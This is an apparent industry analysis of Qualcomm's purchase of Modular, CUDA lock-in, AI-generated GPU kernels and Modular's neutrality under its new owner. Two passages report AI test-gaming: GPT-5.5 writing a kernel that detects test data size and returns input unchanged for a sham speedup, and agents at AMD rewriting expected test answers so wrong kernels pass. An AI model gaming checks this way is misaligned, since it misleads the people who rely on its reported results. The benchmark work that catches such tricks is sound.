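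The word "perpetually" is harder to defend. After MiniMax released its M3 model in June 2026, AMD says it took the lead in a public speed test within days, before Nvidia caught up. Shan and colleagues, who often criticize AMD, also found its performance on M3 competitive. A chip maker can evidently close much of the gap if it assigns enough engineers to the problem.

Google is an even better counterexample. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that at the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mostly because of its own TPUs. XLA freed Google from depending on CUDA, though it never gave the whole industry one portable platform, which is the standard Lattner applies.

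For years, developers with portable code also had little reason to move it off Nvidia's chips, because those chips were usually the best available for AI.

### Buyers who can already leave

Inference makes it easier to leave CUDA. A company that serves one finished model needs fast versions of only the kernels that model uses, perhaps a few dozen, while researchers may need any of the thousands in a framework. Nvidia (2026) reports that inference has overtaken training as the main use of AI computing. Marshall Choy, chief business officer of the Korean chipmaker Rebellions, told Business Insider that CUDA no longer determines which chipmakers succeed in inference, though his company competes with Nvidia.

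Training a new model design is harder to move to other chips. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses three kinds of attention and sends each token through some of its 256 separate parts, called experts. According to an AMD article, these features broke assumptions in Megatron-LM, a common training program, and AMD's engineers had to adapt their software before the model could train on AMD's GPUs.

Whether a company saves money by moving off Nvidia's chips depends on how much it spends on them. Suppose moving its models takes 20 engineers at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year, and other chips do the same work for 20% less. The company breaks even if it would otherwise spend $50 million a year on Nvidia's chips. If better software cuts the cost of moving to $1 million a year, the break-even point falls to $5 million. Portable software therefore matters most to medium-sized buyers, because the largest can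 already afford to move.

The largest buyers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But they are less free to switch away from CUDA than that share suggests, because they rent many of their chips to customers with their own CUDA code.

Anthropic shows how far a large AI developer can move beyond Nvidia's chips. It runs its Claude models on over a million of Amazon's Trainium chips and has arranged to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. It also buys from Nvidia and will take 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, with the first gigawatt due in early 2027, according to James's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (2026).

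Large buyers can gain from portable software even if they stay with Nvidia, because a believable threat to leave helps them negotiate. AMD is already competing hard on price. According to Shan and colleagues, it offered OpenAI and Meta rights to AMD stock that could be worth slightly more than the chips they buy, if they buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600.

### Kernels written by AI

AI models can now do much of the porting. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had moved part of an internal model's work to AMD's MI355X in about three days. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that the job used to take up to 12 months and that Claude wrote almost all of the kernels.

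The work covered prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads its input, and reached a usable speed, according to 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026). That speed may still be well below the chip's maximum, and producing the answer puts different demands on a chip. Anthropic also had reasons to promote the result, because it sells Claude and AMD has agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company. Still, Anthropic is about to receive a very large number of AMD GPUs and would lose a lot of money if its software ran badly on them.

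In another case, the startup Infinity said its AI agents built CUDA-like software for the chip company d-Matrix in ten hours. That is impressive if the software is complete, but 凤凰网's article doesn't report the software's speed or list the operations it supports. Bing Xu, founder of the AI software company INT21, cautioned in the same article that people still have to check and optimize AI-generated code.

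Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, provide a stricter test. They gave seven AI models 247 programming tasks, from single operations to whole (mostly older) neural networks, and asked for CUDA kernels that would beat PyTorch on an Nvidia H200. Each model had five independent attempts and could not test or revise its code. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced these results:

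| Task | Correct | Average speed (PyTorch = 1) | Tasks faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 99% | 0.90 | 52% |
| Short chains of operations | 99% | 0.85 | 65% |
| Whole neural networks | 96% | 0.92 | 32% |

Overall, GPT-5.5's kernels ran at 0.88 times PyTorch's speed. Under the benchmark's usual rules, they would have scored 1.43. Most of the difference came from a setting that lets PyTorch use the GPU's matrix units for 32-bit numbers. The usual test leaves this setting off, so a generated kernel could beat PyTorch just by using those units.

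Some kernels also passed the tests without doing the required work. One task was to replace negative numbers with zero, but the usual test data contained none. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the size of the test data and returned the data unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues caught such tricks by repeating each test with larger, smaller and negative numbers.

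AI can probably do more for portability than these results show. The models tested date from May 2026 or earlier, and engineers normally let an agent run its code, measure it and try again. A developer can also keep PyTorch's kernel wherever the new one is slower. Most importantly, the AI had to beat libraries that Nvidia has tuned for years. On a new chip with poor libraries, a kernel at 88% of the best possible speed would be very useful.

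Agents that can test their code are already useful on AMD's GPUs. Shan and colleagues describe a team of two or three people who used such agents to fix serving software for newly released models, work they say would have been impossible a few months earlier. AMD's own agent, GEAK, made one complete system about 22% faster. AMD's *GEAK V3* reports gains in three kernel languages, including HIP and Triton.

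AMD's developers also had to stop agents from making wrong kernels pass by rewriting the expected answers in the tests, so GEAK now discards any changes an agent makes to the test files. Agents have also worsened AMD's shortage of development machines, because they need GPUs for testing and one engineer can run dozens of agents at once.

### Does this make Modular more useful or less necessary?

If an AI agent can write a good kernel for any chip in a few days, each chipmaker could have its own kernels without hiring a large team, and the industry would have less need for a common kernel language. This would weaken the main economic argument for Modular, which is that rewriting kernels costs too much. Agents may also write better CUDA or Triton than Mojo because they were trained on far more of it.

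On the other hand, agents working on a new chip still need a compiler, a way to combine kernels into a model, a server and reliable tests. Modular supplies most of these, and its open code gives agents hundreds of thousands of lines of examples. Shared code also lets engineers fix some errors once instead of once for every chip, although they still have to test each fix on every chip.

Modular took 14 days to tune its software for AMD's MI355 in 2025 (Modular, 2025). The software ran on the new GPU unchanged from the start because it already supported AMD's earlier GPUs. This shows how much time a good starting platform can save, although the 14 days can't be compared directly with Anthropic's three because the two teams did different work. An agent using Modular's platform might have been faster than either team.

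AI agents probably make Mojo less necessary for saving programmers' time and make MAX more useful as a place to put the kernels, though the kernels can also go into vLLM and PyTorch. Modular will keep an advantage only if agents produce faster or more reliable code with its tools than with Triton and vLLM, and none of these tests compared the two sets of tools.

### Nvidia's response

Nvidia is making its own tools easier to use. In December 2025 it released cuTile, which lets programmers describe work on tiles of data in Python while the compiler manages the threads, much as Triton does. This removes one reason to leave CUDA, since developers can write simpler code while still using Nvidia's tools. But cuTile produces code only for Nvidia's GPUs, so it doesn't reduce lock-in.

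Nvidia uses AI agents as well. Ankit Patel, a vice president there, told Business Insider that they speed up CUDA's development and let the company test it more widely. Agents probably help Nvidia's challengers more, though, because they start with few kernels and Nvidia already has thousands.

Nvidia has also opened some of its software to competitors. In June 2026, it accepted code for AMD's GPUs into NIXL, its library for moving data between machines. Another product, NVLink Fusion, lets other companies connect their chips to Nvidia's systems. If NIXL and NVLink Fusion become standard, Nvidia could keep much of its influence over data centers even as CUDA matters less.

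### Whole systems and scarce chips

The most important competition is now between groups of chips rather than single chips. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts and uses only a few for each token. Each GPU stores 32 experts when eight GPUs share the model but only four when 64 share it, which leaves more memory for users' conversations. Nvidia reports that spreading a later DeepSeek model across more GPUs produced up to 2.28 times as many tokens per GPU.

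The GPUs then have to exchange data constantly, and the software has to coordinate them. AMD has most of the necessary pieces, but they don't always work together. Shan and colleagues report that, in one setup, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 80% on a mathematics test when handling 64 requests at once, compared with about 94% at other loads. A portable kernel language would not by itself prevent such errors.

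SemiAnalysis also measures complete systems with its AgentX benchmark, which replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents on more than 1,000 chips (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* reports that Nvidia's systems were up to five times cheaper per token than AMD's when both ran the model GLM 5.3 with SGLang at 150 tokens a second per user. A discount on AMD's chips could hardly make up for that difference. In the earlier example of a typical accelerator, the purchase price is about three-quarters of the total cost, so even a free chip would cut the cost per token by less than a factor of four.

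However, the result depends heavily on the model and the software. With AMD's own serving software, ATOM, the MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs, at some speeds for the model Kimi K3. CUDA doesn't guarantee good speed even on Nvidia's own chips. Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs did poorly on the same model because nobody had written tuned kernels for them, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*.

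Software can also change the ranking quickly. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* shows that new versions of SGLang and better ways of dividing the model made Qwen3.5 run up to 19 times faster on the MI355X between February and May 2026. But much of the gain comes from months of tuning by people who know the chip and the model, and no compiler does that work automatically.

Shortages limit the effect of portable software too. A company cannot move to AMD's chips if AMD cannot deliver them, and Shan and colleagues report that production of AMD's first large rack system, Helios, is growing slowly. But shortages also give buyers a reason to make their software run on several makers' chips, so they can use whichever are available.

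### Signs that CUDA's hold is weakening

Nvidia's revenue is a poor measure of CUDA's hold, because it can grow quickly even while Nvidia's market share falls. Other measures, such as the hardware that researchers name in their papers, would show a change sooner. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that mentions of AMD's accelerators in papers rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, but that Nvidia still dominates.

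| Measure | Position in 2026 | Sign of a weaker hold |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per token for new models | AMD close on some models, up to five times dearer on GLM 5.3 | Similar costs on several makers' chips within a week of release |
| vLLM's blocking tests | AMD short of 90% of Nvidia's coverage | Equal coverage for AMD and at least one other maker |
| Research papers | AMD mentions nearly doubled from a low base | New methods appear first in Triton or Mojo, with CUDA versions later |
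| Medium-sized buyers | Five giants own 71% of capacity | Companies without kernel engineers buy other makers' chips |
| Nvidia's profits | Operating profit was 60% of revenue in fiscal 2026 | The margin falls while demand is still strong |

The most direct evidence for Modular would come from a customer that used MAX to move a busy service from Nvidia's GPUs to another maker's chips, then published the engineering hours the move took and the cost per token before and after. The evidence would be stronger if the customer later moved the service back just as easily, because that would show that the software had not replaced one kind of lock-in with another.

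## How did the industry react, and can Modular stay neutral under a chip maker?

Most analysts liked the deal but thought its success depended on Modular staying neutral, and some developers doubted that a chip maker would allow that. Since Qualcomm took over, Modular has kept supporting rival chips and made much more of its code public. But little obliges Qualcomm to continue, apart from the licenses on code that is already public.

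### Analysts

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, called the purchase a strategic move beyond hardware. In the firm's *Qualcomm acquires Modular to add open software chops* (2026), he said the key question was whether Modular could keep working across platforms under an owner that has its own inference products.

NAND Research's *Qualcomm Acquires Modular for its Hardware-Agnostic AI Software Layer* set a similar condition in June, saying that if the software "stays credibly open", Qualcomm will own one of the few software layers that can make a non-Nvidia chip a low-risk choice. The firm's *Modular ModCon 2026* (2026), published after Modular's August conference, was more positive. It credited Qualcomm with choosing open infrastructure over the closed platform that "many feared", but warned that other hardware makers had not yet had time to test its neutrality. NAND Research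 discloses that it does paid work for many technology companies, possibly including the ones it writes about.

ABI Research's *Dragonfly Roadmap Plus Modular Acquisition Dominate Investor Day* (2026) treats neutrality as a selling point. AMD's software is open source but built for AMD's own chips, whereas Modular's could also run on the accelerators that large cloud companies design for themselves. That would make it easier for those companies to install Qualcomm's machines alongside their own.

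Some of ABI Research's advice would strain that neutrality, however. The firm recommends that Qualcomm put its new accelerators into Modular Cloud and offer popular open models on them. That would promote the chips, but also give Modular a reason to tune each new model for Qualcomm's hardware first.

Peddie thought Qualcomm now had every incentive to pay for Modular's strategy, but did not understand why it hadn't handed the software to Khronos, the industry group that manages the OpenCL standard. He expected the next 18 months of work on libraries to matter more than the compiler's release.

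### Developers

On the day of the announcement, a user called monte wrote on Modular's forum that the acquisition would not help with the fear of a "rug-pull", in which a company attracts users with promises of openness and then withdraws them. Modular had sold itself before its programming language, Mojo, reached version 1.0, and Mojo's compiler was still closed. Monte wanted Modular to hand Mojo to an independent organization like the Rust Foundation, which supports the programming language Rust.

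Another user, Yordan, replied that developing a language costs money and that a rich owner can help, citing examples such as Apple's Swift and Meta's PyTorch. Monte answered that PyTorch now belongs to an independent foundation, and that Qualcomm earns money from chips and patents and is "not beholden to the promises Chris made". Both trusted Lattner, though, and wanted to see the terms.

In another forum thread, *Open Source even after Qualcomm takeover?*, Kausch doubted Qualcomm's record on open source and called Linux support for its laptop chips immature. Modular's staff told both monte and Kausch that Mojo would still become open source in 2026, but that other questions would have to wait for a community meeting.

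Opinions were just as divided on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One commenter wrote that "Qualcomm is the worst outcome for Mojo", while another congratulated Qualcomm on getting excellent engineers. A third found it funny that a hardware company was buying Modular after Lattner had often explained why such companies fail at AI software. Someone replied that this could be why Qualcomm was buying it.

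These comments come from a small, self-selected group. The forum's main thread on the deal had only seven replies by late August. Still, the comments show that the people who cared most about Mojo worried more about control of the language than about the speed of the software.

### Customers, partners and rival chip makers

The Chinese AI company MiniMax is the clearest example of a large customer using Modular after the deal. Modular said in August that it was serving MiniMax's M3 model at billions of tokens a minute. MiniMax needs a fast, cheap service, so its use of Modular is weak evidence about whether it expects the company to stay neutral.

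Microsoft is helping Modular bring Mojo to Windows. Logan Iyer, a Microsoft vice president, said the company was "excited" about it. But Microsoft has its own reasons to support Qualcomm. Qualcomm's processors run many Windows laptops, and Microsoft plans to use Qualcomm's memory technology in its data centers.

The startup d-Matrix is a more telling supporter because it sells inference accelerators that compete with Qualcomm's. Its chief executive, Sid Sheth, called the partnership with Modular "a natural fit". A small chip maker has less to lose from such a partnership than AMD or Nvidia do, since it can't easily pay for a complete software platform itself.

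AMD appeared on stage at ModCon, which NAND Research considers a sign that at least one major chip maker is willing to build on software that a competitor owns. The sign is encouraging but weak, because a company can send a speaker to a conference without sharing any secrets. AMD would show much more confidence if it gave Modular details of an unreleased GPU or assigned its own engineers to Mojo.

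Modular's August announcement covers software for Nvidia, Amazon and Google chips but includes no statement from any of the three companies. Modular does not always need a chip maker's cooperation to support its chips. Nvidia publishes enough documentation for outsiders to write compilers for its GPUs, and engineers at the services company HTEC did most of the work of adding support for Google's TPUs. Support for a company's chips is therefore poor evidence that the company approves of Modular's new owner.

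### The promises

Qualcomm and Modular made several promises. Modular has already kept one of them, and it is the only one the public can enforce.

| Promise | Source | What makes it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| An open ecosystem across makers' chips | Qualcomm, July 29 | Only the licenses on published code |
| Support for chips that compete directly with Qualcomm's | Modular, August 18 | No known contract |
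| Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud continue as products and brands | Qualcomm, July 29 | Individual customers' contracts, if they cover it |
| More investment in all three | Qualcomm, July 29 | No amount or period stated |
| A standalone company in Los Altos | WIRED, June 24 | No period stated beyond "the foreseeable future" |
| An open-source Mojo compiler in 2026 | Modular, before and after the deal | A license that Qualcomm cannot withdraw |

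In its July press release, Qualcomm promised "expanded investment and support" for Modular's products but gave no figures. Such a statement isn't a contract with developers. US securities law prohibits companies from knowingly misleading investors, but a company that means what it says and later changes its mind usually hasn't broken the law.

The independence that WIRED described in *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion* is also weaker than it sounds, because a subsidiary can have its own name, office and managers while its parent sets the budget and decides what to build. The acquisition agreement may contain firmer commitments to Modular's former owners, but outsiders normally cannot enforce them.

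Regulators can make such a promise binding. In 2023 the European Commission approved Broadcom's purchase of the software company VMware only after Broadcom committed to protecting Marvell, a rival in storage adapters. For ten years, Broadcom must give Marvell the access needed to make Marvell's adapters work with VMware's software. Broadcom must also keep the staff who help rivals separate from the team that makes its own adapters. Qualcomm mentioned no such conditions when it closed the Modular deal.

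### The argument against neutrality

Modular can often support a chip already on sale without the maker's help. But to have fast kernels ready the day a chip ships, its engineers need confidential design details months ahead. In 2025 AMD could share those details with an independent software company, but now it would be sharing them with part of Qualcomm, which competes with AMD in processors for PCs and data centers.

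Confidentiality agreements and separate teams would reduce the risk but not remove it. An engineer who learned, for example, that AMD's next GPU would have twice as much fast memory couldn't forget this when Qualcomm asked for advice on its own design. Lattner would also oversee both teams. Qualcomm's profile of him says he now leads its AI software strategy from edge devices to data centers, so he has a direct interest in what competitors are planning.

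Even if rivals share everything, Qualcomm could favor its own chips in how it assigns Modular's limited number of engineers. Suppose 60 of them write kernels, ten for each of six chip makers, and tuning a new chip takes 60 engineer-weeks. Each maker waits six weeks. If Qualcomm moves four engineers from each of the other five teams to its own, its team grows to 30 and its next chip is ready in two weeks, while the others wait ten. Modular could still truthfully say that it supports all six makers.

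Qualcomm has a reason to favor its own chips. It gives away most of Modular's software, so it has to earn back much of the $3.1 billion by selling chips, and time spent on AMD kernels helps AMD sell GPUs instead. Even without sabotage, support for other chips could suffer if managers fix Qualcomm's bugs first, or design a new feature around Qualcomm's memory layout and adapt it to other chips later.

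In a June press release, Qualcomm described Modular's developer community as "vendor-neutral" but promised "optimal day-zero performance" only on its own new AI hardware.

Rivals can anticipate this. If AMD expects Modular to put Qualcomm's chips first, it will share less with Modular and assign its engineers to vLLM and Triton instead. Modular's software will then run worse on AMD's chips, and Qualcomm's will look better by comparison. Modular could lose its neutrality this way even if nobody at Qualcomm decides to end it.

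### Why Qualcomm might keep Modular neutral anyway

The main argument that Modular will stay neutral is that its software would lose most of its value if it worked well only on Qualcomm's chips. Qualcomm expected $0.3 billion of data-center revenue in fiscal 2026, while Nvidia takes in more than $90 billion a quarter. Few developers would learn a language for such rare hardware. Qualcomm needs people to adopt MAX on the Nvidia and AMD GPUs they already have, because only then would it be easy for them to move to Qualcomm's accelerators later.

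This is a strong argument against dropping support for rivals, but a weaker one against giving them slightly worse support. Suppose 1,000 companies adopt neutral software and 5% of them later buy Qualcomm's accelerators, giving it 50 customers. If favoring Qualcomm's chips raised that share to 8%, 625 adopters would be enough to produce the same 50 customers. Qualcomm would therefore gain from favoritism as long as fewer than 37.5% of the companies left.

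The numbers are invented, but they show that the outcome depends on how easily users notice favoritism and how easily they can leave. Leaving is fairly easy for a company that runs common models, because vLLM and SGLang can serve them too, but harder for one that has written many of its own kernels in Mojo. Users would notice at once if Modular dropped AMD, but they might take a year to notice that new AMD features always arrived three months late.

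The reply also becomes weaker if Qualcomm succeeds. Software that makes switching easy helps a company with a tiny share of the market, but as its share grows, the company has more customers to lose, and Nvidia's example shows how profitable it can be to keep them. Developers therefore have more reason to trust Qualcomm's neutrality in 2026 than they would if it reached its target of $15 billion in data-center revenue.

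Rival chip makers can also avoid depending on Qualcomm's goodwill by writing the support for their chips themselves, as HTEC did for TPUs, and keeping it private until launch. This protects their secrets and doesn't rely on Modular's engineers, but it works only if they can get the rest of Modular's code and are allowed to change it.

### What the licenses protect

Modular released the Mojo compiler as planned, fulfilling a promise that Willison traces back to May 2023.

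| Code | Terms | Can others copy and continue it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mojo compiler, tools and standard library | Apache 2.0 with LLVM exceptions | Yes |
| MAX kernels | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| MAX graph compiler, runtime and support for CPUs and GPUs | MAX License | They can change it and sell products built with it, on Modular's terms |
| Support for Qualcomm's accelerators | Not published as of October | No |

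The Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use, change and sell the code, provided they keep certain notices. The LLVM exceptions remove most of that requirement for programs compiled with Mojo. The permission is irrevocable, so Qualcomm could put future versions of Mojo under stricter terms but could not withdraw the permission for versions already published.

The license also covers patents, which matters because Qualcomm makes billions of dollars from its own. Anyone who contributes code under Apache 2.0 licenses the patents that the code would otherwise infringe. The license counts a company and its parent as one entity, and Modular published the compiler after the deal closed, so the permission probably extends to Qualcomm's patents. It applies only to the software, so AMD would get no right to use Qualcomm's patents in its chips. Users who sue claiming that Mojo infringes a patent lose their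 patent license.

If Qualcomm neglected or closed Mojo, others could fork it, meaning they could copy the last open version and continue developing it. This worked with the popular tool Terraform. After HashiCorp put it under a restrictive license in 2023, companies that relied on Terraform forked it as OpenTofu.

A fork needs engineers as well as a license. Twenty compiler engineers at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which AMD or Google could easily afford but a group of volunteers could not. The new project would also need its own name, because Modular's trademark policy lets the company withdraw permission to use its names and logos "at any time, for any reason".

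MAX is less well protected. Modular titled its October announcement *MAX is now source available and open to everyone*. "Source available" usually means that people can read the code but that the license has conditions open-source licenses don't allow. Modular said it designed the license partly to avoid fragmentation, in which each chip maker ends up with its own incompatible version.

The worry about incompatible versions is reasonable, since they would defeat the purpose of portable software. But the ability to prevent them also gives Qualcomm power over its competitors. A chip maker that fell out with Qualcomm might want to make such a version. Before building on MAX, it would need its lawyers to check whether the license allows this and whether Modular can change the terms later. They would have much less to worry about with Mojo.

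The unpublished code is a smaller concern. Anyone can inspect MAX's code for AMD GPUs, but its code for Qualcomm accelerators is not public, probably because it is new. Modular has promised to publish it. Until then, outsiders cannot check whether the compiler gives Qualcomm's chips special treatment.

Even the best license lets developers take the code elsewhere but gives them no vote on what Modular does next. Modular has accepted outside changes to the standard library since 2024. When it published the compiler, it wasn't ready to accept them there, though it hoped to by the end of 2026. Modular believes that small teams design better languages than committees, and the slow progress of OpenCL supports this view. But this approach means that a company now owned by Qualcomm decides which changes to accept.

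To stay neutral, Modular has proposed an alliance of chip makers, model developers, cloud companies and data-center operators. It said in August that members would help shape the platform's direction, and in October that it would launch the alliance within a few months. How much the alliance protects Qualcomm's rivals will depend on whether members can outvote Qualcomm or only advise it.

### Modular's record under Qualcomm

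Modular has not slowed down or narrowed the range of chips it supports since the deal closed. Its first release afterwards, version 26.5, extended support for Apple's GPUs back to 2020's M1. According to Modular, the release also cut the delay before the first token on Apple's M5 by a factor of about 1.4 for long inputs. Apple largely no longer needs Qualcomm's modems, so this work brings Qualcomm no obvious benefit.

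Mojo's website dates version 1.1 of the language to September 17. Modular's forum lists version 26.6 of the platform in September and 26.7 in October. The October source code release also covered the parts of MAX that support GPUs, so other chip makers can now study and improve them.

The August announcements are weak evidence of Qualcomm's influence, because Modular must have done most of the work before the sale. The later releases are better evidence, but they too came within three months of the sale. AMD's MI455X will be a harder test because it needs many new kernels. If Modular supports it as promptly and as well as it supports Qualcomm's AI250, it will have shown that it can treat a direct competitor fairly.

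Removing the device limits from the MAX license helps Qualcomm's customers as much as AMD's. An earlier license, which expired in 2025, let companies use Modular's software commercially on any number of ordinary CPUs and Nvidia GPUs, but on no more than eight accelerators of other kinds. Kausch had pointed out in June that rules favoring Nvidia would look odd once Modular supported Qualcomm's chips. AMD and Qualcomm both want customers to leave Nvidia, so the change does not show what Modular would do if their interests conflicted.

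The account of the work on the Cloud AI 100 is the best public evidence of how engineers spend their time. Reyes and colleagues write that Modular's and Qualcomm's engineers worked "side by side" for several months and designed some features together. They also plan to support the AI200, AI250 and AI300. Modular has not described a joint effort of that size with any other chip maker since the sale.

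Some of that work could also help rivals, however. Modular's interface for controlling accelerators assumed that they worked like GPUs, so the engineers had to adapt it for Qualcomm's accelerator, which works differently. They are now making the interface more general so that other hardware companies, including new ones, can connect their chips more easily.

Lattner's new job covers much more than Modular. In September he spoke at Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit about using one set of software from edge devices to data centers. Modular still has a founder in charge, with Davis as general manager, but Lattner, the best-known defender of its neutrality, is now responsible for the success of Qualcomm's own AI software.

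Both founders were still involved with Modular's products in the autumn. The company scheduled a public Q&A on the MAX license for November 10, with Lattner and Davis as the speakers. Their involvement is weak evidence about whether the rest of the staff stayed. Those employees would be much harder to replace as a group, and their departures would attract less attention.

### Two earlier purchases by chip makers

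Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD in December 2025 raised the same question. SchedMD develops Slurm, free software that decides which jobs run on which machines in a cluster. More than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers used it, including many with AMD's or Intel's chips. Nvidia said it would keep Slurm open source and "vendor-neutral", and Qualcomm said much the same about Modular.

Slurm's license, the GPL, gives users stronger protection in one respect, because it requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share the source code of the changes. Apache 2.0 has no such rule, so Qualcomm could sell a version of Mojo with closed improvements for its own chips. Nvidia could do the same with Slurm only if every copyright holder agreed.

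Slurm also depends less on chip makers' secrets than Modular's software does. It requires information about how many GPUs a machine has and how they are connected, but not about how to multiply matrices on them. AMD can therefore keep working with SchedMD without revealing much about its next chip. But Nvidia dominates the market and has more to gain than Qualcomm from tying customers to its hardware. Nvidia's SchedMD deal is less than a year old, too recent to rule out subtle favoritism, such as support for new AMD systems arriving a few months late.

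Intel's purchase of Codeplay, announced in June 2022, is a closer match and has a longer record. Codeplay, a Scottish company, made compilers for SYCL, the open standard for programming chips from different makers, and had worked for several of Intel's competitors. Intel kept it as a subsidiary under its own name.

Codeplay's support for rival chips grew after the sale. In December 2022 it released add-ons that let Intel's compiler produce code for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. But in September 2023 Codeplay ended support for its own compiler, ComputeCpp, and directed users to Intel's open-source compiler. Customers could still write portable code, but they depended on a compiler that Intel led. Qualcomm's promise to keep Mojo and MAX as products would rule out a similar change, if Qualcomm keeps it.

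That same month, Intel, Arm, Google Cloud, Samsung, Qualcomm and other companies founded the UXL Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, to manage oneAPI, Intel's SYCL-based platform. Qualcomm therefore has experience with the kind of independent body that monte and Peddie wanted for Mojo.

Neither Nvidia nor AMD was a founding member, and SYCL has not become a common way to run language models. Intel's ownership did not stop Codeplay from supporting competitors' chips, but the two largest GPU makers still did not back the platform. For Modular, a foundation would probably do more to reassure developers than to persuade AMD or Nvidia to assign engineers to Mojo.
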